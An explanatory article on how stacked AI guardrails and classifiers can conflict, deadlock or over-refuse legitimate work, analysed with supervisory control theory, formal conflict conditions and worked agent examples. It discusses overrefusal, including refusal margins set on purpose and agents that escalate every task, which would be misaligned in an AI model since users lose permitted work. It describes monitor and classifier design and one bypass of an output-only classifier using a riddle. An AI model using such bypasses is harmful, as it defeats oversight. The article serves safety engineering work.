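# When stacked AI guardrails conflict, deadlock or cause overrefusal

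## What is a guardrail stack, and when does it block useful work?

A guardrail, which engineers often call a filter, is a component that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or planned actions and can block them. Most guardrails sit around large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and many are themselves smaller AI models. Companies usually put several guardrails on the same system. The whole set, including the refusals that the developer has trained into the model, is a guardrail stack.

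The layers are meant to stop misuse and accidents, but they also stop legitimate work. Sometimes no single filter is responsible, because each can follow a sensible rule while together they leave no way to finish a task. Control engineers developed a theory of this problem in the 1980s for factories and communication networks, and a few researchers have begun to apply it to AI.

### One request on its way through

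Suppose an engineer at a hospital asks a coding agent to check whether a newly published security flaw affects the appointment server and, if so, to patch it. An agent here means a language model that can call tools to run commands, read files and fetch web pages. The request is legitimate, but it concerns a security flaw, a subject that guardrails against hacking are designed to detect.

The first guardrail is the input classifier, a small model that scores how dangerous the prompt looks. A high score often doesn't trigger a refusal by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic in which a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends about a tenth of it to a slower, more accurate one. Only the second can refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model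 released in September, describes a similar pair, a fast classifier that only sorts by topic and a "safety reasoner" that compares the model's response with a list of threats. The hospital's request would almost certainly trip the topic classifier, and whether it was blocked would then depend on the reasoner.

The next layer is the model itself, which the developer has trained to decline certain requests. OpenAI can adjust this boundary for individual accounts, so two people can send the same prompt and get different answers. The model declines a broader range of security requests from users OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

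An output classifier reads the reply, usually while the model is still writing it. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past a classifier that saw only the reply. In their illustration, a riddle about capturing "winter's breath" draws out disguised instructions for making hydrochloric acid, and the answer looks harmless without the question. So they replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also has classifiers that check the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. When these show a suspicious pattern, the reply pauses partway through until a second check releases it or ends it.

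A chatbot would be finished at this point, but the agent still has to patch a server, and each of its tool calls can be refused. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes one system for checking these calls. Calls that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, pass immediately. Shell commands, web fetches and most other consequential calls go to a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the bare commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow a call. According to Anthropic's documentation, any deny rules the user has written run before the classifier and apply regardless of how it would have judged the call. After a call runs, a probe scans its results for planted instructions, but it only adds a warning and does not block anything. OpenAI also runs a monitor that checks an agent's reasoning and actions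 as it works and can pause or end the whole conversation.

### The veto rule, and why builders keep adding layers

The usual way to combine all these verdicts is a veto. Write gᵢ(x) = 1 if guardrail number i admits the item x, and 0 if it refuses. Then

admit(x) = 1 exactly when g₁(x) = g₂(x) = … = gₙ(x) = 1.

In a guardrail stack, a single denial blocks an action even if every other rule permits it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) call this "deny-overrides" in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, build the same logic into a gate with four checks. A proposed tool call runs only if it names a known action, its arguments pass a validator, its preconditions hold at that moment, and a supervisor permits it. Many builders run the checks in sequence and stop at the first refusal, as *Evaluating and Improving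 the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) does, which saves computation without changing the outcome.

Not every part of a stack can block a request. In Anthropic's cascade, a flag from the lightweight first classifier only triggers a closer check, so it makes sense to treat the two stages as one guardrail with one verdict. The probe that adds warnings cannot block anything. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve even when the user asks for them, such as sending secrets to an outside address. To proceed, the user has to leave the mode or run the command by hand.

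Developers stack guardrails because each one is an imperfect defence, but together they make the model very difficult to misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives this standard reason. Security engineers call the approach defence in depth, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that the major AI companies and safety researchers have increasingly converged on it. It works best when the layers fail on different inputs. If two classifiers are trained on the same data, one trick may fool both. For this reason, OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards".

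That reasoning covers only attackers. Under the veto rule, the hospital's engineer must also get past every layer, and layers that err on different inputs will also wrongly block different legitimate requests. How fast those errors add up has to be measured, and builders have been slow to do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

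### Overrefusal, deadlock, livelock

A stack can get in the way of legitimate work in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

- Overrefusal: a nurse asks which painkillers are dangerous together, and a classifier turns the question down as a request about poisoning.
- Deadlock: one guardrail refuses any change to a database until a backup exists, another refuses to copy patient records anywhere, and the agent has no step left.
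- Livelock: one guardrail sends back every report that does not name its sources, another sends back every report with a person's name in it, and the agent rewrites the report forever.

Overrefusal concerns a single request or action, and companies sometimes choose it deliberately. Anthropic sets its safety classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls this a "safety margin", and it made the margin for its model Fable 5 wider than in any earlier launch. It launched the model with almost all biology queries refused because it judged that misuse in that field could be catastrophic, even though it expected the refusals to frustrate legitimate users.

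Blocking, which takes the form of deadlock or livelock, is a property of the whole system. Either blocking or overrefusal can occur without the other. Anthropic reports that when its tool-call classifier wrongly refuses an action, the agent usually finds another route, and the mistake adds one retry. A system can also block when every refusal is one that the rule's author would defend. In the database example, both rules are defensible and each guardrail applies its own rule correctly, so an audit of each filter separately will find nothing to fix.

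Livelock is the harder of the two to notice because the agent looks busy throughout. Anthropic addresses it by counting refusals. After three in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and escalates the task to a human, or the process ends if no human is available. This is a sensible backstop, but it doesn't measure progress, so an agent that kept repeating permitted steps would never trigger it.

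### Why safety and completion need separate requirements

A guardrail stack that refuses everything is very safe but worthless. It prevents dangerous recipes, leaked passwords and deleted databases, unless something already under way can do the damage without further help. Yet this stack fully satisfies any specification that lists only forbidden outcomes, as most guardrail policies do.

Each added refusal makes it easier to meet the requirement that nothing bad happens, but can only make it harder to meet the requirement that the task can still finish. Someone therefore has to write down the second requirement and check it separately. Testers already keep two scores for single requests. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, recorded how many harmful requests OpenAI's safeguarded model refused and how many benign ones it let through. Neither score measures whether a forty-step task can reach its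 end. *MENTOR* (2026), a protective layer for agents that use tools, comes closer because at each point in a task it works out which calls would be unsafe and, separately, which would make progress.

### The theory of supervisors

Control theory had mostly dealt with quantities that change smoothly, such as temperature or speed, which engineers describe with differential equations. A factory line instead jumps from one condition to another when a machine starts, finishes or breaks. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) dates the start of a control theory for such systems to around 1980, and its first publication, by Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham, to 1982. Computer scientists found the mathematics trivial, control engineers found it irrelevant, and one anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The main paper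 was accepted by the third journal it was sent to.

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey of the theory, draws its examples from manufacturing, communication protocols, traffic and databases. One of the simplest is a single machine that can be idle, working or down. Four events move it between these states. When idle, it can take a part and start work. When working, it can finish and become idle again, or break down. When down, it can be repaired and become idle again.

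The plant is the system being supervised, here the machine, modelled as a set of states and the events that move it between them. Some events, such as starting work, are controllable, which means that something outside the plant can prevent them. Others, such as a breakdown, are uncontrollable. A supervisor is a rule that determines which events may happen next, based on the sequence of events so far. It can prevent only controllable events, and it cannot force any event to happen. A completion state, which Ramadge and Wonham call a marker state, is one in which a task counts as done. For the machine, this is "idle", the end of a work cycle. The supervised system is nonblocking if it can still get to a completion state from every state it can reach. A machine that could not return to idle after a breakdown would be blocking.

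Another example in the same survey shows why a supervisor should be more than safe and nonblocking. A cat and a mouse live in a maze of five rooms, with separate one-way doors for each animal, except for one cat door that cannot be closed. The supervisor opens and shuts the other doors. For safety, it must never let the animals meet, and for completion, both must always be able to return to the rooms they started in. Locking every lockable door from the start satisfies both requirements, because the animals never meet and are already home. Ramadge and Wonham therefore also require the greatest possible freedom of movement. In their solution, one animal stays confined while the other wanders, and when both are home, either may set out. A safe, nonblocking supervisor is maximally permissive if it refuses nothing that another safe, nonblocking supervisor could allow. Wonham and colleagues trace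 this idea to the concern that disabling everything would often count as a formal solution.

### From the factory to the agent

Gu and Zhu carry this vocabulary over to a language-model agent almost term by term.

| Supervisory control | An AI agent behind a guardrail stack |
|---|---|
| Plant | The agent with its tools, files and accounts, before any guardrail acts |
| Event | A tool call, a tool's result, a message, a human's decision |
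| Controllable event | Whatever a guardrail can refuse: a tool call, an outgoing message, a write to memory |
| Uncontrollable event | Whatever it cannot refuse: the result of a call, an approval or rejection by a human, an incident elsewhere |
| Supervisor | A guardrail that admits or refuses the next step in the light of what has already happened |
| Completion state | The task is finished |
| Nonblocking | However the run has gone so far, some permitted way to finish remains |

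The theory also has a counterpart to the veto rule. When two supervisors run side by side, an event can happen only if both allow it. Ramadge and Wonham point out that two supervisors that are each nonblocking may block when combined this way. This case, called conflict, is the reason for applying the theory to guardrails.

Gu and Zhu's completion states also include runs where the agent gives up without acting or hands the task to a human. Under this definition, a stack that makes the agent give up on every task can still be nonblocking. They address this by assigning a penalty based on how a run ends. If "nonblocking" is supposed to mean that useful work can get done, giving up should not count as completion.

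All of this is an analogy, and its fit needs testing. Gu and Zhu name four assumptions that must hold before a guarantee about the model applies to the running system. The model must start in a state that matches reality. Each real step must correspond to the right step in the model. Any state the model treats as acceptable must actually be safe. No action or outside event may bypass the gate. They show how a system can fail if any one assumption does not hold. For example, the software might record a call that deletes the production database as one that deletes the test copy, or the agent might reach the deployment service directly from a command line. The theorem that rests on these assumptions covers only safety.

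A supervisor can only withhold permission, so nonblocking means only that a way to finish exists. A language model may never propose the step that leads there. In the classical theory, a disabled event does not occur, whereas an agent gets the refusal back as an error message and may try again, which takes another run of the model.

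## Why can filters that work alone block everything together?

Two supervisors can conflict even in a very small system. Take a customer-support agent that has to update a customer's account. It begins in state 0 with an empty session, the working memory that holds a customer's data during a conversation. The agent has three tool calls:

- r reads the customer's ID into the session and leads from state 0 to state 1.
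- f clears the session and leads from state 1 back to state 0.
- u updates the account. It works from either state and completes the task.

Clearing the session wipes everything, including any record that the agent has checked the ID.

Two teams now each add a guardrail. The fraud team's Rule A forbids u until the agent has read the ID. The privacy team's Rule B forbids u while ID data is in the session, because updates go into a log that many employees can read.

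| State | Possible calls without guardrails | With Rule A | With Rule B | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (session empty) | r, u | r | r, u | r |
| 1 (ID in session) | f, u | f, u | f | f |

Under Rule A alone, the agent reads the ID and then updates the account. Under Rule B alone, it updates the account straight away, or clears the session first if it has already read the ID. In both cases it can finish from every state it can reach, so each rule is nonblocking by itself. With both rules in the stack, u disappears from both rows, so the agent can never update the account. It can read the ID, clear the session and repeat this forever, and neither rule blocks those calls, so the result is a livelock. If the agent couldn't clear the session, the same two rules would produce a deadlock right after the first r.

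The rules in this example conflict because clearing the session erases the record of the ID check. If Rule A kept its own record, the agent could read the ID, clear the session and then update the account, which satisfies both rules. The one-line descriptions of the rules would be the same in both versions. Whether two rules conflict can depend on exactly what information each one stores, which is a good reason to specify them formally.

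### Rules as sets of runs

Ramadge and Wonham describe a system by the runs it can produce. A run is a string of events, such as rfru, and a set of strings is a language. The empty string, ε, is the run in which nothing has happened yet. For a plant G, L(G) is the set of all runs, including unfinished ones, and Lₘ(G) is the set of runs that end in a completion state. Without guardrails, the finished runs of the account agent are u, ru, rfu, rfru and so on.

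A prefix of a string is any beginning of it, from ε up to the whole string. The prefix closure of a language K, written pr(K), collects all the prefixes of its strings:

pr(K) = {s : st ∈ K for some string t}.

If K contains finished runs, then pr(K) contains every partial run that can still grow into one of them. This gives a short definition of nonblocking. A system is nonblocking when

L(G) = pr(Lₘ(G)),

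which means that everything the system can do is the beginning of something it can finish.

We can now write a rule as a language K, the set of finished runs in Lₘ(G) that the rule accepts. A guardrail cannot enforce every such K, because it cannot prevent uncontrollable events. K is controllable if, whenever s is in pr(K) and an uncontrollable event σ can happen next in the plant, sσ is also in pr(K), so no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted run into a forbidden one.

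*Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, 2024) illustrates a violation with an office printer. One specification lets the printer start jobs but deletes the "broken" state, which means the printer must never break down. No supervisor can enforce this specification, because it can't prevent a paper jam once the printer is working. It can rule out such breakdowns only by never letting the printer start. Guardrail policies can contain the same mistake. A rule that lets an agent open any web page but requires that no page contain planted instructions is not controllable, because the page's content arrives as the result of a call. Unless the guardrail blocks the call itself, such pages will sometimes get in.

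Ramadge and Wonham prove exactly when enforcement is possible. A nonblocking supervisor whose finished runs are the non-empty language K exists if and only if K is controllable and

pr(K) ∩ Lₘ(G) = K.

The equation prevents a rule from changing what counts as finished. If the rule allows a run that is finished by the plant's definition, that run must also be finished by the rule's definition.

Rules A and B each meet these conditions when checked alone. Both are controllable because every event in the example is a tool call that a guardrail can refuse, and neither rule changes what counts as finished.

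### The nonconflict condition

Two languages K₁ and K₂ are nonconflicting when

pr(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pr(K₁) ∩ pr(K₂).

The left side contains the partial runs that have a possible ending both rules accept. The right side contains the partial runs that have a possible ending K₁ accepts and a possible ending K₂ accepts, even if the two endings differ.

The left side of this equation is always contained in the right side. If s is in pr(K₁ ∩ K₂), then some continuation t puts st in both K₁ and K₂, so s is in both pr(K₁) and pr(K₂).

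When the other half fails, there is a partial run s with two continuations, t₁ and t₂, such that st₁ satisfies K₁ and st₂ satisfies K₂, but no single continuation satisfies both rules. Each rule alone would let the agent finish from s. Under the veto rule, the agent can complete neither t₁ nor t₂, because each violates one of the rules.

The account example can be computed in full. Let A be the set of finished runs that Rule A accepts, and B the set that Rule B accepts:

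A = {ru, rfru, rfrfru, …}

B = {u, rfu, rfrfu, …}

In A, the update always comes directly after an r. In B, it comes either first or directly after an f. No string does both, so A ∩ B is empty, and the prefix closure of the empty set is also empty. The separate prefix closures are

pr(A) = {ε, r, rf, rfr, rfrf, …} ∪ A

pr(B) = {ε, r, rf, rfr, rfrf, …} ∪ B

and they have the first part in common:

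pr(A) ∩ pr(B) = {ε, r, rf, rfr, rfrf, …}.

The two sides of the nonconflict condition are therefore the empty set and an infinite set. The infinite set is the loop in which the agent reads and clears forever. It includes ε, the empty sequence, so the task is impossible before the agent makes its first call, however well the language model plans.

### When separate supervisors do work together

Suppose K₁ and K₂ are each non-empty and controllable, and neither redefines completion. If they are also nonconflicting, their intersection K₁ ∩ K₂ has these same properties, and two separately built supervisors running side by side enforce it without blocking.

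To prove that the intersection is controllable, take a partial run s in pr(K₁ ∩ K₂) and an uncontrollable event σ that can happen next. The run s is in both pr(K₁) and pr(K₂) by the half of the equation that always holds. Each language is controllable, so sσ is also in both. The nonconflict condition then places sσ in pr(K₁ ∩ K₂).

Two supervisors running side by side allow exactly the runs that both allow. If each is nonblocking, those runs form pr(K₁) ∩ pr(K₂), and the finished ones among them form K₁ ∩ K₂. The combined system is nonblocking if and only if every run it can produce is a prefix of a finished one, which is the nonconflict condition. So two supervisors that are each nonblocking block together exactly when their languages conflict.

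Ramadge and Wonham's survey also contains an example of small supervisors that work together without conflict. Two machines put parts into a buffer with room for three, and another machine takes parts out. The supervisors must keep the buffer from overflowing, keep the last machine from taking from an empty buffer, and ensure that repairs happen in the right order. A single supervisor for all of this has 96 states and 302 transitions. The modular version uses a handful of small automata. The one that prevents overflow tracks the number of empty slots minus the number of feeding machines at work, and prevents those machines from starting when the count is zero. Together, the small supervisors allow exactly what the large one allows.

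If two teams each build the least restrictive guardrail that enforces their own rule, and the guardrails don't conflict, the pair also blocks nothing that a single, jointly designed guardrail would have allowed. A rule that is not controllable as written always has a largest controllable part, which gives the least restrictive supervisor that can enforce the rule. When the largest controllable parts of two rules are nonconflicting, their intersection is the largest controllable part of the combined rule.

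But mild filters can still conflict. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) describes the standard procedure of computing one supervisor per requirement. Each supervisor is safe, nonblocking and maximally permissive for its own requirement, but the collection can still be blocking. Rules A and B are of this kind. Each refuses only the updates it is meant to refuse, so if a reviewer asks each team whether its filter is too strict, the team will correctly say no.

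### Lists of forbidden actions never conflict

A language is prefix-closed if it contains all its own prefixes, so that K = pr(K). Ramadge and Wonham note that any two prefix-closed languages are nonconflicting. If K₁ and K₂ contain all their prefixes, so does their intersection, and both sides of the condition reduce to K₁ ∩ K₂.

A policy that only lists forbidden actions is prefix-closed, because if a run contains no forbidden action, no beginning of it does either. So a team that writes its guardrails purely as prohibitions and then checks them for conflicts will never find any.

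The account rules show how misleading this can be. Written as prohibitions, Rule A accepts every run, finished or not, that contains no update from state 0, and Rule B accepts every run that contains no update from state 1. Both rules accept ε, r, rf, rfr and so on, which form a prefix-closed language. The check finds no conflict, yet the agent never updates an account. The check can find the conflict only after someone has specified that the system's purpose is to produce runs ending in u.

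### Escalation hides the problem

Many builders would give this agent a way to hand a stuck task to a human. Add an event e that leads from state 0 or state 1 to a new state, "escalated", and let both rules permit it. If "escalated" counts as a completion state, the calculation changes. The set of finished runs acceptable to both rules now contains e, re, rfe, rfre and so on. Every partial run in the loop can end with e, so

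pr(A ∩ B) = pr(A) ∩ pr(B) = {ε, r, rf, rfr, …} ∪ {e, re, rfe, …}.

The rules are now nonconflicting and the stack is nonblocking, but the agent never updates an account. It only forwards messages to the support staff, which could be done more cheaply without it.

The trouble is that one label, "complete", covers two very different outcomes. De Queiroz, Cury and Wonham (2005), in *Multitasking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, developed a version of the theory that keeps them apart. Each class of task gets its own label, which they call a colour, and a state can carry several colours or none. For a colour c, let L_c(G) be the set of runs that end in a state with that colour. The system is strongly nonblocking for a chosen set of colours if

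L(G) = pr(L_c(G)) for every colour c in the set.

At every point, the system must be able to complete a task of every class, though each class may need a different continuation. In *Supervisor synthesis for discrete event systems with colored marking*, Singer (2008) contrasts this with a weakly nonblocking system, which only has to be able to complete a task of at least one class, or colour. The account agent with escalation is weakly nonblocking.

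The stronger requirement must hold from every reachable state, so it suits a system that keeps working. If the model stopped at "escalated", no update could follow, and even an agent without guardrails would fail the test. The model therefore needs an event n, a new customer writing in, that leads from both "updated" and "escalated" back to state 0.

The agent can now reach both colours from every state with no guardrails, with Rule A alone, or with Rule B alone. With both rules together, it can still escalate from every state but cannot reach "updated" from any of them, so the stack fails.

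The main existence theorem carries over as well. *Hierarchical and Decentralized Multitasking Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Schmidt, de Queiroz and Cury, 2007) restates it: a strongly nonblocking supervisor for a coloured specification exists if and only if the specification is controllable, respects the plant's own definition of completion for each colour, and is itself strongly nonblocking. The ordinary theory is the special case with a single colour. Any specification that fails this test has a largest part that passes, though that part can be empty. For the account agent it is empty, because no supervisor can obey both rules and keep updates possible. The fault therefore lies in the rules, and a better implementation would not help.

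Even an agent that could update accounts but escalated every single one would count as strongly nonblocking.

### What deserves its own colour

A single completion label can also cause the opposite error, a false report of conflict in a system that works well. Singer's example is an elevator that runs between two floors. One component models its movement and another models its doors, and a specification forbids moving with the doors open. The designer wants the elevator to always be able to move and the doors to always be able to open, so "moving" is a completion state of the first component and "open" is a completion state of the second.

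In the ordinary theory, a combined state counts as complete only if every component is complete at the same moment. The elevator would have to move with its doors open, which the specification forbids, so a usable elevator counts as blocking. With separate colours, the two tasks can take turns and the conflict goes away. Guardrails that each define completion in their own terms could raise false alarms in the same way. If one filter counts a task as complete when the session is empty and another when the session contains an ID, the two conditions can never hold at once, though the agent may reach each state repeatedly.

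Colours can also stand for conditions other than products or finished jobs. Schmidt and colleagues apply the method to a model factory with eight devices that makes two products, a block with a conical pin and a block with a painted cylindrical pin. They require eight colours, two for the finished products and six for conditions such as certain buffers being able to become empty, or the mill and the lathe being able to work at the same time. With just one label for "a product is finished", the check would pass even if a supervisor let the factory reach a state from which it could make only one of the two products.

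For the support agent, a privacy team might also want a colour for "session empty", so that a customer's ID can never get stuck in the session. The extra colour is unnecessary here because, after every update, the uncontrollable arrival of a new customer returns the agent to state 0, where the session is empty. If the agent can always reach "updated", it can therefore always reach "session empty" too. *Redundant Tasks in Multitasking Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Schmidt and Cury, 2009) gives general conditions for dropping such a colour. In its example, a conveyor belt feeds a machine, and if the machine can always process another part, the belt must always be able to become empty.

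A related approach starts from the specifications instead of the tasks. *Mutually nonblocking supervisory control of discrete event systems* requires that whenever the system completes a run allowed by one of two specifications, it can go on to complete a run allowed by the other. The method is intended partly for telephone networks, where services that work separately interfere when a customer has both. This is probably the older problem most similar to stacked guardrails, because there too different people design the parts and someone else turns them on together.

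### Testing rules in pairs is not enough

With only two rules, there is just one combination to check. With more, it is tempting to test every pair. This doesn't work.

Suppose a shop owes a customer a refund, and its agent can pay in three ways: back to the card (a), as a voucher (b) or by bank transfer (c). Each payment completes the task. Three teams each write one rule. The payments team forbids a, because the agent would have to handle card numbers. The fraud team forbids b, because thieves resell vouchers. The privacy team forbids c, because bank details must not leave the company's systems. The finished runs that the rules accept are

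K₁ = {b, c}, K₂ = {a, c}, K₃ = {a, b}.

Any two of these languages are nonconflicting. For the first pair, K₁ ∩ K₂ = {c}, and

pr(K₁ ∩ K₂) = {ε, c} = pr(K₁) ∩ pr(K₂).

The other pairs work the same way, each leaving a different payment. No payment is in all three sets, so K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ K₃ is empty, and so is its prefix closure. But ε is in the prefix closure of each set, so the two sides differ and the three rules conflict. This time the result is a deadlock, because the agent has no permitted step.

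The example extends to any number of rules. If there are ten ways to finish and ten rules that each forbid a different one, any nine rules leave one way to finish, but all ten together leave none. Testing every group of rules up to a fixed size therefore doesn't guarantee that a larger set will work. The definition of nonconflicting has to apply to the whole set at once. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) defines it this way: languages are nonconflicting if the prefix closure of their combination equals the combination of their prefix closures.

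Companies usually add guardrail filters one at a time, so they can miss this problem. In the refund example, the privacy team's new rule passes when tested alone, with just the payments filter, or with just the fraud filter. The problem appears only when the team tests the rule with both existing filters running together.

Pairwise tests can also reject a stack that works. Suppose an agent can either answer a complaint directly or open a case file. Once a file is open, one rule permits only one way of closing it, and another rule permits only a different way. These two rules conflict, since an agent that opens a file can never close it. A third rule that forbids opening files removes the conflict, because the agent can still answer directly. Control engineers sometimes add an extra supervisor for this purpose and call it a coordinator. A coordinator can only withhold permission, so it could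 not help the account agent, which has no working route.

### Rules that share no events

Some combinations don't need to be checked for blocking. Masopust notes in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* that nonblocking systems with no events in common are always nonblocking when run together.

When two such systems run side by side, each can still finish from any point through some sequence of its own events, t₁ for the first and t₂ for the second. If t₁ happens first, the second system stays where it was, because none of the events in t₁ belong to it. Then t₂ can happen without moving the first system out of its completed state, so both finish. This argument fails in the account example because the event u belongs to both rules, so neither can reach completion unless the other also allows u.

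This result applies only when the systems are completely separate, including the parts of the plant they act on. A guardrail on an agent that books meeting rooms and a guardrail on another agent that resizes images would qualify, as long as neither agent depends on the other. Guardrails on a single agent working on a single task almost never will. In the refund example, the three rules refuse different events, but they still conflict because a, b and c are alternative ways of doing the same job in the plant.

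When systems do share events, a common cause of blocking is that they require those events in different orders. Cai gives an example with two shared events, β and γ. One automaton must execute β before γ, and the other must execute γ before β. Each can finish alone, but together they can execute neither event, because a shared event needs both automata to take part. An agent would be blocked in the same way if one guardrail required a security scan before a legal review and another required the review first. In Cai's example, each automaton also has a private event that it can repeat at the start, so the combined system can keep running without making progress.

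Two automata can conflict even if they share only one event. Cai concludes that they can't, because a single event leaves no order to disagree about, but Masopust gives a counterexample with two nonblocking automata whose only event is a. In another counterexample, one automaton is finished after an even number of a's and the other after an odd number. Each alone can always finish with at most one more a, but together they can never finish because no number is both even and odd. Both automata always allow a, so they conflict only over what counts as finished.

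## How can a set of rules be checked for conflict before use?

The nonconflict condition compares sets of runs, and these sets are usually infinite, so nobody can test it by listing runs. If the plant and the rules have finitely many states, a search through those states can determine whether the condition holds.

1. Build the combined automaton. Each of its states records the state of the plant and whatever each rule remembers. An event can happen only if the plant can produce it and every rule allows it.
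2. Search forward from the starting state, following every possible event, until no new states turn up. For each new state, note which event led there and from where.
3. Mark the completion states.
4. Search backward from the completion states, following events in reverse, and mark every state found.
5. Report each state that the forward search found and the backward search missed. The notes from step 2 give the sequence of events that leads there.

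If the check reports no states, the system is nonblocking. Otherwise, the agent can reach each reported state but cannot finish the task from it. Every event in such a state leads to another reported state, because otherwise the agent could still finish. A reported state with no possible events is a deadlock, and a loop of reported states is a livelock. The best place to look for a repair is usually the event that takes the agent from an unreported state to a reported one, because that event makes the task impossible to finish.

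Both searches visit each transition only once, so their running time is proportional to the size of the combined automaton. Masopust notes that a standard graph algorithm can also do the check in linear time.

Two extensions to this procedure add little work. Checking several colours means repeating steps 3 to 5 for each one. Checking controllability means looking at each state found in step 2 and confirming that no rule refuses an uncontrollable event that the plant could produce there.

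### Three versions of the account example

In the original account example with Rules A and B, the forward search finds state 0 and state 1. The backward search starts at "updated" and finds no other state, because no permitted call leads to "updated". The report therefore lists state 0 with the empty sequence and state 1 with the sequence r.

In the version where Rule A keeps its own record of the ID check, the combined state has to include that record.

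| Session | ID check on record | Permitted calls |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | r |
| Contains ID | Yes | f |
| Empty | Yes | r, u |
| Contains ID | No | f (but no run leads here) |

The forward search reaches "updated" and every row except the last. The backward search goes from "updated" to the empty session with a check on record, then to the session that contains the ID, then to the starting state. It reaches every state that the forward search reached, so the system is nonblocking.

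Suppose an audit team then adds Rule C, which forbids clearing the session once an ID check is on record, because the session is evidence. The agent can still read the ID, but after that it has no permitted call. The backward search goes from "updated" to the empty session with a check on record and stops there, since only f led to that state. The report lists the starting state and the deadlock after r. A reviewer who looks at one request at a time could easily miss this, because the rules still permit an update when the session is empty and a check is on record, even though the agent can no longer reach that state.

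### Why the search gets expensive

Each rule can multiply the size of the combined automaton. A rule that records one yes-or-no fact can double it. For a plant with 1,000 states, ten such rules can produce 1,000 × 2¹⁰ states, or about a million, and thirty can produce about a trillion. Masopust reports that a program by Robi Malik handled several practical systems with 100 million states on standard computers, without any special data structures. That would be enough for about sixteen rules in this example.

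Faster programs cannot fully solve this problem. Masopust collects the results from complexity theory on how much time and memory conflict checking requires. These results assume deterministic automata, in which the current state and the event always determine the next state.

With a fixed number of automata, the check is NL-complete. NL contains the problems that an algorithm can solve by guessing steps while storing only a few positions in its input, and "complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class. Every problem in NL also has an ordinary algorithm that runs in polynomial time. A team with a plant and three guardrails can therefore let each automaton grow, since doubling the size of all four makes the combined automaton at most sixteen times as large. But the number of automata is the exponent, so the polynomial bound is of little help to a team with forty automata.

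If the number of automata is unrestricted, the check is PSPACE-complete. Rohloff and Lafortune (2005) proved this in *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems* for a range of problems, including whether a suitable supervisor exists. A modest amount of memory is enough, because an algorithm can hold a few combined states at a time and recompute the others as needed, but all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Rohloff and Lafortune also considered working out each decision while the system runs. They found that this helps less when the plant consists of many modules than when it is one large automaton. So waiting until run time to look for dead ends in a guardrail stack probably doesn't avoid the exponential worst case.

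The check is NP-complete when any number of automata share exactly one event, such as the tick of a common clock. For problems in NP, a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution, but finding one may take very long. Masopust's proof uses the same idea as the automata that finish after an even or an odd number of events. It assigns a different prime number to each true-or-false variable in a logical formula. Dividing the number of ticks by that prime leaves a remainder of 0 if the variable is false and 1 if it is true. Small automata count the ticks in repeating cycles and treat a count as unfinished if it leaves any other remainder or violates part of the formula. They can all finish at once only if the formula has a solution.

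Engineers can give an NP problem to a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas. These solvers often handle large cases quickly, but they aren't guaranteed to. This result could matter for independent timers and rate limits, but guardrails on one agent usually share many events because they judge the same tool calls.

### Ways around the cost

These are worst-case results, and real systems often have structure that a better method can exploit. In *Modular Nonblocking Verification Using Conflict Equivalence*, Flordal and Malik avoid building the full combined automaton. Their program combines a few automata and simplifies the result, then keeps adding more and simplifying until only one small automaton is left.

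The simplification must not change the answer. Flordal and Malik call two automata conflict equivalent if replacing one with the other never changes whether the whole system blocks, whatever else the system contains. Once the program has combined some automata, some events may occur only within that combination. The program replaces these events with an unlabelled "silent" step, then applies several reduction rules. One rule merges states that the system enters in the same ways and that offer the same next events. Another applies to sequences of events that might lead to a dead end. If the rest of the system allows such a sequence, the whole system will block, so the program can collapse everything after the sequence into a single dead state.

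Silent steps can make an automaton nondeterministic, so the same visible events may lead to different states. Flordal and Malik require that the system can finish from every state it might be in. Masopust's definition is weaker for these automata and requires only that every sequence of events can be continued to a finish. An automaton can satisfy it and still have a dead end, if the same events could also have led to a state from which it can finish. An agent in that dead end is still stuck, so the stricter definition is the right one for guardrails.

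Flordal and Malik tested the program on a desktop computer with 512 megabytes of memory. One model of a BMW central locking system consisted of 65 automata with about 4.5 × 10¹⁰ combined states. The check took five seconds, and the largest automaton the program built had 1,897 states. They also tried the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which neighbours at a round table share forks and can all end up waiting for each other. With 1,024 philosophers, the model has more than 10⁶⁷⁴ states, and the program found the blocking in 41 seconds. A toy railway with only 13,680 states took 12 seconds, longer than the locking system, so the number of states is a poor guide to how long a check will take.

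Many guardrail rules keep very little state, which makes a stack easier to check. But if every rule applies to the same tool calls, few events become silent until late in the process, so there is less to simplify. A stack with separate rules for email, payments and files should be easier to check than one in which ten rules all apply to every shell command.

*A Framework for Compositional Synthesis of Modular Nonblocking Supervisors* (Mohajerani, Malik and Fabian, 2014) describes a related method that computes a working supervisor instead of only answering yes or no. This method also simplifies the parts before combining them, in a way that guarantees the same final result. A program using it computed nonblocking supervisors for systems with more than 10¹⁴ reachable states in under 30 seconds. The method works best on models made of many small automata.

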